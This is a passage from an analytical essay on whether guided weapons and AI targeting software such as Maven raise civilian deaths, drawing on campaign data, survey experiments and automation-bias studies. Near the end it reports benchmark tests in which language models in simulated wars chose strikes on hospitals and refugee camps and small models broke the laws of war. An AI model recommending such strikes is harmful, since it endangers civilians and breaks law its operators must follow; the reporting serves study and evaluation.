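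The defence is weaker if the alternative is a larger force of well-trained troops. RAND's researchers thought that more American soldiers on the ground could have reduced the harm in Raqqa, because they could have identified targets better than a distant analyst watching video. In eastern Mosul, elite Iraqi counterterrorism units led the advance. In the west, where the streets were more crowded, less disciplined units often led, and the coalition and its partners used far more munitions. The coalition could also have left civilians a way out, though Islamic State might have blocked it. Airwars notes that neither Mosul nor Raqqa had an evacuation corridor, while local deals let some people leave Aleppo and Eastern Ghouta. Each of these options would have meant a longer battle, more escaped fighters or more dead soldiers, and in Raqqa the United States chose to keep its own losses low.

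## Did precision cause the extra strikes, or did politics?

Air forces carried out more strikes after their weapons became more accurate, but that doesn't show that accuracy was the cause. In the same decades, the United States acquired new enemies who lived among civilians, loosened and tightened its rules on whom it could kill, and entered wars with no obvious end. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes even with older weapons. There are few historical cases in which only accuracy changed. Cases in which accuracy stayed the same while strikes or deaths changed a great deal are easier to find, and survey experiments can fill some of the gap.

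### Two centuries of unintended deaths

The longest series of figures seems at first to count against precision. In *Tallying Collateral Damage*, a 2009 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter estimated that unintended civilian deaths in wars between states averaged 84 a year from 1823 to 1900 and 1,688 a year after 1990. Their share of all civilian deaths rose from 17 to 59 percent.

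Carpenter took her figures from a dataset that Alexander Downes, another political scientist, had built to study why governments target civilians. It covers 100 wars up to 2003. For each, it gives estimates of civilian deaths and records whether there is evidence of deliberate targeting, such as indiscriminate bombardment of cities, starvation sieges, massacres or forced relocation. If a state used none of these methods in a war, Carpenter counted all the civilians it killed as unintended deaths. If it used any of them, she counted none.

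This rule can produce a rising trend by itself. Suppose a state massacres 9,000 civilians in one war and kills another 1,000 by accident. Under the rule, none of these deaths count as unintended. If the state later fights a similar war without the massacre and again kills 1,000 civilians by accident, all 1,000 count. The recorded number of unintended deaths rises, although accidental deaths have not increased and 9,000 fewer people have died. Carpenter called the measure crude and thought her numbers were probably too low. They probably are, but the undercount is largest in periods when states often targeted civilians.

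Her percentages also imply that deaths in wars with deliberate targeting rose from about 410 a year to about 1,170. Accurate weapons are unlikely to be the reason. The world's population more than quadrupled between the two periods, and the later one covers only 14 years, so one or two large wars could determine its average. The count also includes people killed by artillery and rifles. It compares nineteenth-century armies, which had no bombers, with armies that had everything invented since, and guided bombs are a small part of that difference.

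### More strikes with the same weapon

American drone strikes in Pakistan multiplied while the weapon stayed much the same. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) reports that the United States carried out two strikes there in 2006 and four in 2007, when it could target only named leaders. After it began to allow signature strikes in 2008, if no civilians were nearby, the number rose to 34 that year, 53 in 2009 and 119 in 2010. American drones had been firing guided missiles since 2001, so better accuracy can't explain a thirtyfold increase in three years.

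The new rules are the best explanation for the rise in strikes, but there are other possible ones. The war in neighbouring Afghanistan was growing, a new president took office in January 2009, and the CIA may have had more aircraft. The rules explain the later fall in strikes less well. The US government tightened them from early 2012, but strikes had already dropped to 73 in 2011, when relations with Pakistan worsened after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

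Accuracy may also have influenced the targeting rules. Walsh and Schulzke see the signature strikes as a sign of growing confidence in drones, and it is hard to imagine a president approving the use of unguided bombs against unidentified men in a partner country.

In Afghanistan, air strikes increased when ground operations did. *Chasing Success* (Sewall 2016), a history of the US Air Force's efforts to spare civilians, describes a 2009 study by Air Force analysts. An Army general had just suggested that the coalition would rely less on air strikes if it had more troops on the ground. The analysts matched 25 incidents of civilian harm with 64 air strikes between January 2006 and July 2008, and found that both air strikes and civilian casualties rose with ground operations. Air strikes had also risen with ground operations in Iraq, and in Vietnam tactical sorties had declined as American troops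 left.

The Air Force had a motive for reaching this conclusion, since it shifted some of the blame to the Army, and 25 incidents is a small sample. But ground commanders had requested almost every bomb that fell in Afghanistan, so the link was probably causal. This casts some doubt on the RAND researchers' view that more American troops could have reduced the harm in Raqqa. Those troops might have identified targets better, but they would also have called for air support when they came under fire.

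### Saudi and Emirati aircraft in Yemen and Syria

If accuracy determined how an air force treats civilians, the same air force should treat them similarly wherever it fights. *A New Autocratic Way of War* (Bales and Mutschler, 2025) compares two campaigns by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They chose their own targets in Yemen, but in Syria they attacked Islamic State as part of the American-led coalition.

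The coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates carried out more than 25,000 air raids on Yemen between 2015 and 2022. *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, by Bales and Mutschler, cites Yemen Data Project figures showing that over a third of the raids hit civilian sites such as farms, markets, fishing boats, hospitals and water works. The project could not identify the target of another 39 percent, which leaves at most 28 percent known to have hit military targets. The raids on civilian sites were all in the west of the country, which the Houthi movement controlled, and Bales and Mutschler conclude that the aim was to make the area unliveable. In Syria, where American officers provided the intelligence and the targeting rules, Saudi and Emirati strikes focused more narrowly on military targets.

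The same governments and air forces fought both campaigns with guided weapons, but the enemies and the stakes differed. The Houthis had seized the capital of a country on Saudi Arabia's border and fired missiles at Saudi cities, whereas in Syria the two states were junior partners in an American-led campaign. The comparison also can't separate the effect of American rules from that of American intelligence, because accurate coordinates for a barracks also make a pilot less likely to bomb a market by mistake.

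The changes within Yemen are in some ways better evidence, because the enemy and the country stayed the same. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, foreign governments and the press paid more attention to the war, and attacks on civilians declined for a time. The attacks rose again when United Nations monitoring weakened. Foreign pressure was probably not the only reason for the decline, since a ceasefire around the port of Hodeidah began the same winter.

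Bales and Mutschler attribute the difference mainly to politics, because autocrats do not have to fear elections, independent courts or a free press, so civilian deaths do them little political harm at home. But they think accuracy also contributed. For most of the targets in Yemen, they argue, carpet bombing with unguided weapons would have seemed a waste of resources, and guided weapons made it worthwhile to attack wells and bridges one at a time. If so, accuracy led to additional strikes intended to hurt civilians, which is worse than the rebound described earlier. Their argument is plausible, but it depends on what Saudi planners would have thought, and the planners' records are not public.

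Israel's bombing of Gaza is an obvious objection to a theory about autocracies. Bales and Mutschler answer that weaker courts and other weakened checks on the government may have made civilian harm less politically damaging. That may be true, but the theory becomes hard to refute if any democracy that kills large numbers of civilians can be classed as eroding.

### Eleven days in Gaza and eight years in Syria

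An earlier comparison of two Israeli campaigns avoids this difficulty because both took place under the same political system. According to Airwars' *Population density is greatest driver of civilian casualties from strikes in Gaza* (2021), Israeli air and artillery strikes on Gaza probably killed 151 to 192 civilians in eleven days in May 2021. Israel's air campaign against Iranian-linked forces in Syria probably killed 14 to 40 in more than eight years. The toll in Gaza was therefore about 4 to 14 times as high.

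In Syria, Israeli aircraft mostly attacked air bases, convoys and weapons stores away from towns. In Gaza they often attacked militants in residential buildings, and Airwars found 17 incidents in which these attacks killed or injured civilians nearby. Strikes on what Israel said were Hamas tunnels under Gaza City brought down the buildings above and killed between 56 and 68 civilians, at least 41 of them on al-Wahda Street in one night. Even within each territory, more civilians died where more people lived. Damascus accounted for about 45 percent of the civilian casualties in Syria.

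Israel declared more than 1,500 strikes on Gaza in those eleven days, so about one civilian died for every eight to ten strikes. That is far fewer civilian deaths per strike than in the American drone campaign in Pakistan, though what counts as one strike may differ. The total number of civilian deaths was high because so many strikes hit a crowded place in so short a time.

Airwars used the same method for both campaigns, which makes the death tolls easier to compare than most. But the Gaza figures include artillery, deaths at remote Syrian bases may be harder to detect, and the Gaza campaign was more urgent because Hamas was firing rockets at Israeli cities. None of this is likely to explain the whole gap, and neither is accuracy, since the same air force carried out both campaigns. Airwars attributes the gap to population density and the choice of targets. However, the comparison doesn't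 show whether Israel would have attacked apartment buildings in Gaza so often if its bombs had been less accurate.

### Does the promise of accuracy win support?

An experiment can vary the description of a weapon while holding everything else constant. In 2013, Walsh and Schulzke ran one using a made-up news story about a planned American attack on insurgent hideouts near civilian homes in Pakistan. They randomly gave each American respondent one of four versions, which differed in the weapon and in the share of civilians among those killed in similar attacks. After respondents gave their opinion of the plan, they all learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians.

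| Planned attack | Civilian share of deaths in similar attacks | Support (1 = strongly approve, 4 = strongly disapprove) | Change in satisfaction after the attack (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with accurate missiles | 3% | 2.36 | −0.63 |
| Crewed aircraft with accurate missiles | 3% | 2.32 | −0.59 |
| Bombs from high altitude | 35% | 3.01 | +0.09 |
| Bombs from high altitude | 50% | 3.14 | +0.09 |

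The promise of accuracy moved the average answer by 0.65 to 0.82 points on a four-point scale, from disapproval to slight approval. This is a large effect, and whether the accurate aircraft had a pilot made no difference. But respondents were reacting to a stated share of civilian deaths that fell from 50 percent to 3 percent, a larger drop than most real improvements in weapons produce.

The result also supports the opposite argument, that accuracy restrains governments. Respondents who expected few civilian deaths became much less satisfied when civilians died, while the others hardly changed their minds. Those who had read about the drone also wanted to pay each bereaved family roughly $3,000 more than those who had read about the bombs did. Walsh and Schulzke explain this by counterfactual thinking. If a weapon is supposed to spare civilians, people can easily imagine that somebody could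 have prevented the deaths.

Other experiments confirm that Americans care about foreign civilians, at least when a survey mentions them. In an earlier study of 1,248 volunteers recruited online, Walsh found that expected civilian deaths reduced support for a strike in Yemen more than a low chance of success did, and at least as much as about 25 American casualties. In *Too brutal for war* (2026), Allison, Herzog and Sukin asked 1,046 Americans about military strikes that varied in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian casualties. Casualties mattered most, but the type of weapon also mattered independently. Respondents preferred cyber attacks to conventional strikes and conventional strikes to cluster munitions, and often chose a weapon they liked over one that would have killed fewer people. A weapon's reputation can therefore increase support for a strike even when an alternative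 would kill fewer people.

The reputation of future weapons may work the same way. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment, found that Americans' views of autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether they thought the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones.

Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes six experiments by Stephen Roblin in which support for force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. A government that persuades the public its weapons rarely miss may find it easier to present the remaining deaths as accidents. But people may equally assume that an accurate weapon hit what its operators meant to hit.

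All these experiments measure opinion, which does not by itself determine whether leaders order strikes. Leaders sometimes use force without majority support, and much of the drone war took place in secret.

### Taking the pilot out

Drones may also lead to more strikes because no pilot is at risk, regardless of how accurate they are. Two incidents in 2015 suggest that governments treat the loss of a drone differently from the loss of a crewed aircraft. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

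Walsh and Schulzke tested whether this affects public support by describing a planned attack on al-Qaeda camps in Yemen to a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, varying whether drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers would carry it out. The odds of a more supportive answer were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones in this sample, and 35 to 37 percent lower in a second sample of 1,202 people recruited online. Drones and crewed aircraft received about equal support in both samples.

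Respondents expected more American casualties if paratroopers attacked, but roughly the same number of civilian deaths and the same chance of success whichever force was used. People therefore seem to prefer drones to troops because drones keep soldiers safer, and they don't assume that a drone will kill fewer civilians unless someone tells them so.

Even this modest effect may be overstated. Respondents who read that the government has chosen drones may infer reasons for the choice, such as that the area is too dangerous for troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the test in three experiments but let respondents believe that the weather had determined which force to use. Support for drones and ground troops then no longer differed.

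Another experiment by Walsh and Schulzke tested for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. Respondents read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge, and half were told that alternatives such as sending weapons were likely to work. If drones created moral hazard, people should have cared less about alternatives when a drone was available, but they cared about as much. Good alternatives cut the odds of stronger support by 49 percent for drones, 37 percent for crewed aircraft and 55 percent for ground troops, and the gap between drones and ground troops is well within the margin of error.

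The public may not be the right group to test, since officials make the decisions. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a drone for four teams and a plane with four crew members for the other three. All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three that lost a crew.

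These games tested how officers respond to a loss, not whether drones make them more willing to start a fight. For that, Lin-Greenberg relies on other research, which finds that presidents, officials and the public are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* summarises his overall view, that drones lead to more frequent conflicts of generally lower intensity. His games support the claim about intensity better than the claim about frequency. Total harm could rise or fall, depending on whether the additional small strikes kill more civilians than avoiding escalation saves.

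### Sparing civilians to keep bombing

Armed forces can also reduce civilian harm because they want to go on striking. Sewall, a former Pentagon official who later led a military study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, argues that this is largely what the US Air Force did from the 1990s. Civilian deaths in the 1991 Gulf War and in Kosovo had led political and military leaders to restrict air operations, and the Air Force feared further restrictions. It developed new tactics and technology to avoid such deaths, hoping to keep air power a "tool of choice" and preserve its freedom to operate. Sewall does not think moral reasons explain the change, because airmen already believed that they were acting lawfully and ethically.

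Sewall believes the changes saved countless lives. She also argues that protecting civilians often adds no risk for troops. But success raised expectations, so deaths that earlier generations might have accepted now caused outrage, and the Air Force had to improve again. Walsh and Schulzke later found the same effect in their survey on Pakistan, though in the Air Force's case it acted on an institution over two decades.

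Sewall's account is the best evidence that accuracy and the number of strikes are causally linked, because it gives the Air Force's reasons. Whether the link led to more civilian deaths depends on what would otherwise have happened. Suppose 1,000 strikes kill 100 civilians, and leaders are about to halve the number of strikes, which would reduce the deaths to 50. The air force instead cuts civilian deaths per strike by 30 percent and keeps all 1,000 strikes, so 70 civilians die. That is 30 fewer than before but 20 more than under the restriction. Sewall shows that the Air Force wanted to avoid restrictions, but nobody knows how severe they would have been or how long they would have lasted. A restriction could also have prolonged a war or shifted the killing to artillery.

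### Does humane war last longer?

Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor, makes a broader version of this argument in his book *Humane* (2021). He takes up Leo Tolstoy's worry that making war less cruel also makes it easier to accept. Moyn argues that American lawyers and activists once debated whether to fight, but after 2001 concentrated on how to fight, opposing torture and demanding fewer civilian deaths. Governments met some of these demands. Under Obama, drones and special forces operating under legal rules replaced much of the occupation and detention that had provoked protest, and the war went on with little opposition. Moyn thinks reformers made an endless war respectable when they should have been trying to end it, though he does not want crueller wars.

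The argument fits the political history of the drone campaigns better than the length of wars in general. Cruel wars can last many years, as Vietnam and the Syrian civil war did, while the campaigns of 1991 and 1999 ended within weeks or months. Americans may also have tolerated the war on terror because few of their own soldiers were dying in its later years, rather than because it was humane towards foreigners. The survey experiments fit both explanations, since expected American casualties and expected civilian deaths each reduce support.

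Defenders of the reformers can add that people can oppose both a war and its cruelty. Publicity about civilian deaths has sometimes increased pressure to end a war, and if accurate weapons make the public less forgiving of such deaths, they may strengthen the case against the war. Moyn's claim is hard to test because no two wars differ only in how humanely they were fought.

### What accuracy can be blamed for

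The evidence that politics caused the extra strikes is stronger than the evidence that precision did. In Pakistan, strikes increased thirtyfold after the rules changed, while the weapon stayed much the same. The number of civilians killed in Israel's strikes depended far more on its choice of targets and locations than on accuracy. No study has shown that accuracy itself backfired in any of these campaigns.

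Precision may still have contributed, because the political decisions might have been different without it. Officials could approve strikes on unidentified men in Pakistani villages partly because they believed the missiles would hit only those men. The survey evidence suggests that such beliefs win public support, and Sewall's history shows that an air force relied on them. Accuracy probably made many of the extra strikes acceptable, while rules, war aims and fighting on the ground determined how many there were, so it makes little sense to attribute one share of the strikes to precision and the rest to politics. Looser rules would have led to fewer strikes if the weapons had been too inaccurate to use near villages, and there were only four strikes in Pakistan in 2007, when the weapons were accurate but the rules were strict.

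## What does AI change that guided bombs did not?

Guided bombs cut the number of weapons an air force needs for each target. If a bridge takes two bombs instead of a hundred, the same aircraft can attack many more bridges, as long as somebody has found them. Accuracy therefore left air forces short of identified targets rather than weapons. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, observe that guided weapons and drones created a need for whole organisations to find targets. AI speeds up their work.

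If guided bombs lead to more strikes, they do so because each strike seems safe enough to approve. Software that proposes targets can lead to more strikes without making any of them safer. In that respect, its effect is more like that of drones' low cost than that of their missiles' accuracy, and the extra strikes would not count as rebound in the strict sense.

### When the target bank ran out

In 2006 Israel fought Hezbollah in Lebanon for 34 days. According to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, Israeli generals complained as the war dragged on that "The bank has run out of targets". Amos Yadlin, who commanded military intelligence, adopted a method from the air force, which had systematically collected data on enemy missile sites after Soviet-made air defences inflicted heavy losses on its aircraft in 1973. Yadlin extended the method to every kind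 of target. Eventually the chief of staff had a bound book of Hamas targets and could choose one within minutes of a rocket launch from Gaza.

An empty target bank limits a campaign even if no commander wants it to. Refilling the bank removes that limit, and doing so does not always require AI. The target lists for Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999 also grew quickly, but people had to compile them.

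The United States had plenty of raw information and too few people to examine it. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes recorded round-the-clock video that nobody reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day's images from its satellites. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, said his colleagues used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

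### Maven, step by step

Cukor was the founding director of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to Lawfare, a national security publication, one of his colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on drone video for an early demonstration. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data company, became the main partner.

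The Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of the project, now covers most of the targeting cycle. The table combines descriptions from CSIS and from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Puts data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals on one map | Choose which data and algorithms to use |
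| Identify | Draws a yellow box around each possible target | Check the labels and select targets |
| Approve | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse the strike |
| Match a weapon | Ranks the available weapons and aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel | Pick one and order the strike |
| Assess | Shows live video of the result and stores damage reports | Judge the damage |

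The Economist gives an example from Iran. Somebody writes on Telegram, a messaging app, that a missile launcher has driven past their house. Maven can match the message with satellite data on emissions from Iranian military radios, propose the launcher as a target and identify a suitable weapon. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

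Language models, a later addition, let users ask questions in ordinary English. They also search for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, has been used this way, though The Economist reports that Claude does not identify objects in images.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, and warns that criticism of one kind may not apply to the other. Better image processing could reduce misidentification, and so civilian harm, even if the number of strikes stayed the same, whereas faster nomination mainly adds targets. Maven does both, so it could increase or reduce civilian harm.

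Use of Maven is spreading quickly. CSIS estimates from Palantir's growth claims that it grew from 20,000 users in May 2025 to roughly 80,000 a year later. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

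### Ten targets a day, then 300

An unnamed European general told The Economist of Maven's pace, "We are moving from ten targets a day to 300," and added that the aspiration was 3,000. A former NATO general said that work that used to take dozens of people tens of hours could now take two minutes. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, described a classified study in which staff planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the usual manpower.

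Probasco reports an even larger saving in staff. In exercises, about 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an anonymous official from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and language models added a fivefold increase.

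Nearly all these people built Maven, work with it or command those who do. Outsiders cannot check a classified study, and an exercise against practice targets omits much of what makes identification hard in war, such as civilians and enemies hiding among them. The European general also did not say whether he meant targets proposed or targets struck. The direction of the change is clear, since CSIS reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help on the first day of its war with Iran. But none of these claims comes with an error rate, so readers cannot tell from them whether the additional targets were the right ones.

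### Adding targets and errors to the formula

The earlier formula, H = N × h, multiplied the number of strikes by the harm per strike. To include AI, each factor needs splitting:

H = T × a × [(1 − q)c + qw]

T is now the number of targets that people or software propose, and a is the share that commanders approve. With one strike per approved target, T × a is the number of strikes. The part in square brackets is the harm per strike. A share q of the approved targets are misidentified, and each strike on one of them kills w civilians on average. The other strikes hit genuine military targets and kill an average of c civilians each.

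Guided bombs lowered c but did little about q. AI raises T and can push q up or down.

An invented example makes it possible to compare guided bombs with AI. Suppose that a force proposes ten targets a day and approves half of them, and that one in ten approved targets is misidentified. A strike on a genuine target kills one civilian on average, and a mistaken strike kills five. The average strike then kills 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 civilians, so five strikes a day kill seven.

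| Change | Targets proposed per day | Deaths per strike | Deaths per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Better bombs halve c | 10 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| Better identification halves q | 10 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Software proposes 30 times as many | 300 | 1.4 | 210 |
| The same, with no misidentification | 300 | 1 | 150 |

If the number of targets rises thirtyfold and commanders still approve half of them, daily civilian deaths stay level only if civilian deaths per strike fall thirtyfold. In the example, that means a drop from 1.4 deaths per strike to 0.047, or about one death for every 21 strikes. Even perfect identification would fall far short of that, because strikes on genuine targets kill civilians too.

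Deaths per day can be misleading, however. Suppose the enemy has 3,000 possible targets and the force will strike all of them, whatever its speed. At ten a day this takes 300 days, and at 300 a day it takes ten days. In both cases 2,100 civilians die. The faster campaign may kill fewer if the enemy surrenders before the end of the list or if less of the list goes out of date. It may also kill more, because people have less time to flee. But the list is not fixed if software keeps proposing targets during the war. Israel's generals ran out of targets in 2006, and they might not have with such software.

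The number of aircraft and bombs also limits the number of strikes. If the force in the example can carry out only five strikes a day, 300 proposals lead to no more strikes than ten did. Commanders could then choose the five targets with the fewest civilians nearby, in which case the software would save lives. This is probably the best case for a large target bank, but commanders could just as easily pick the five most valuable targets.

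### Targets that go out of date

A target that was correct when an analyst entered it may be wrong by the time the bomb falls. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes killed civilians in Gaza, the military often found afterwards that Hamas had once used the building but had since left, and that families had moved in. The Israeli military rechecked its targets, but not often enough. An outdated entry may also explain the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

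A bigger bank makes this harder to prevent. If 1 percent of targets go out of date each month, a bank of 300 gains three wrong entries a month and a bank of 9,000 gains 90. Rechecking every entry once a month takes ten checks a day for the smaller bank and 300 for the larger one. If software finds the targets but people recheck them, each entry will wait longer for its next check as the bank grows, and q will rise even if every entry was right at first.

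Software could also do some of the rechecking, for example by comparing new satellite images with old ones and flagging a new playground or a removed fence. That would lower q, but only if armed forces gave rechecking the same priority as finding new targets.

### Do people catch the errors?

In both the American and the Israeli armed forces, a person approves each target except in emergencies such as air defence. How much protection this gives depends on whether that person notices when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, can lead them to miss its errors.

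Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a simulated drone mission to test whether people defer too readily to AI. In their first experiment, 135 people completed 12 rounds. In each round they saw a rapid series of eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot then gave its own answer, which was random, though the participants did not know this. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

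When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3 percent of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72.1 percent of rounds, but after the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, barely better than guessing.

The participants could not look at the evidence again and never learned whether the robot had been right. The researchers say they did not mean to reproduce real military procedures. The result is therefore a warning about people who are unsure and cannot check. That could describe an analyst with too little time, but not one who can consult a second source.

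Trained people who can check an AI's advice are less likely to follow it when it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could revise their answers. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent.

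Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when they heard the adviser had been extensively tested, which is sensible if the testing was good. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference between cadets and the public, but they cannot prove it. The cadets also scored much better in the practice rounds, although the gap remained after the researchers controlled for this.

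The experiment probably did more to preserve independent human judgement than Maven is likely to, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Analysts using Maven often see the yellow box first, and then they have no earlier judgement of their own to defend.

A wider review gives some support to the more hopeful view. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the nine had used paid online participants, who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

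People can also ignore software that is right. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. In their experiment, cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because people were counted as following advice only if they switched to it. Those whose first answer already agreed with the advice therefore seem to have been counted as rejecting it.

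Better software does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong about 20 of every 100 targets and reviewers miss 30 percent of the errors, so six wrong targets get through. If the system's errors fall to ten per 100 but reviewers become less careful and miss 60 percent of them, six still get through.

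### Seconds for each decision

Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour with Maven, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The European general's figures also imply less time per target as the number of targets rises. A single approval desk working day and night would have 2.4 hours per target at ten targets a day, just under five minutes at 300, and 29 seconds at 3,000.

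A force can avoid this by adding reviewers, and some decisions, such as whether to strike a tank in an empty field, need little time. But each added reviewer reduces the staff savings that made the software attractive. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

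### Language models choosing targets

If language models suggest courses of action, it matters which actions they tend to favor. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (October 2025), Drinkall tested three models in a simulated air conflict. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all played by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. In every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The list included five strikes on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, such as a railway station.

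Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model.

| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian-target strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets only about 1.4 percent of the time. That is still far too often, because attacks on such targets are illegal. The models also chose deadlier strikes as the conflict went on. Drinkall estimated the death toll of each civilian or dual-use strike from three similar historical attacks, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

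Half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. Drinkall had no human players for comparison, so the study cannot show that officers would have done better. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested, which were GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 from 2025.

More recent tests still find large differences between models. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The leading closed models mostly complied with the laws of war, but small models designed to run on equipment in the field broke them in nearly 70 percent of cases. Models that reasoned step by step before answering committed fewer violations. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested 21 models on 519 questions about military law and ethics, also found substantial variation.

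A force that can use a leading model at headquarters therefore faces a smaller risk than a unit whose poor connection forces it to rely on a small model. None of these tests covers the whole process Maven's users work in, where people and other software come between the model's suggestion and the strike.

### More targets or better ones?

Law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that AI widens what counts as a target. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), they describe how systems turn associations, patterns of behaviour and estimates of risk into reasons to attack. A vehicle that moves unusually can become a target, and so can a building that houses civilians as well as suspected militants. The result, they write, is "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets". They add that states increasingly accept a certain level of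 civilian harm as proportionate without first taking the slower precautions that the law requires.

If they are right, AI raises T and probably also q, because the evidence against the added targets is weaker. The signature strikes in Pakistan are a precedent, although officials widened the set of targets by changing the rules and did not need today's AI. Software adds the ability to search for suspicious behaviour across a whole country's phones and vehicles, which would take far too many human analysts.

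Dorsey and Moffett also cite the number of civilians killed in Iran, about 1,700 by their account, as a reason to doubt that AI makes war more precise. This is weak evidence because a death toll alone does not give the harm per strike.

One officer who uses these systems told The Economist that the software tends to be better than a harried human analyst at identifying civilian objects. Commanders say that they have tested the tools for almost a decade and that each target comes with a confidence level. The officer's claim is plausible, because tired analysts are easy to improve on, and those in Khan's Pentagon files had sometimes spent only seconds looking for civilians. Software can examine every frame of a long video and compare every site with the no-strike list, but it cannot detect a family inside a building if the camera did not record them.

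The officer gave no figures. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since 2024, so those results may be out of date, but nobody has published newer ones. In their post *Algorithms of war*, International Committee of the Red Cross advisers Stewart and Hinds (2023) had already questioned the claimed benefits for civilians and the value of a faster tempo.

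How a force uses the software may matter more than how accurate it is. An Israeli source told The Economist that AI can help a good intelligence officer reduce collateral damage, but that it will produce more targets for an officer who just wants more and cares less about who gets hurt.

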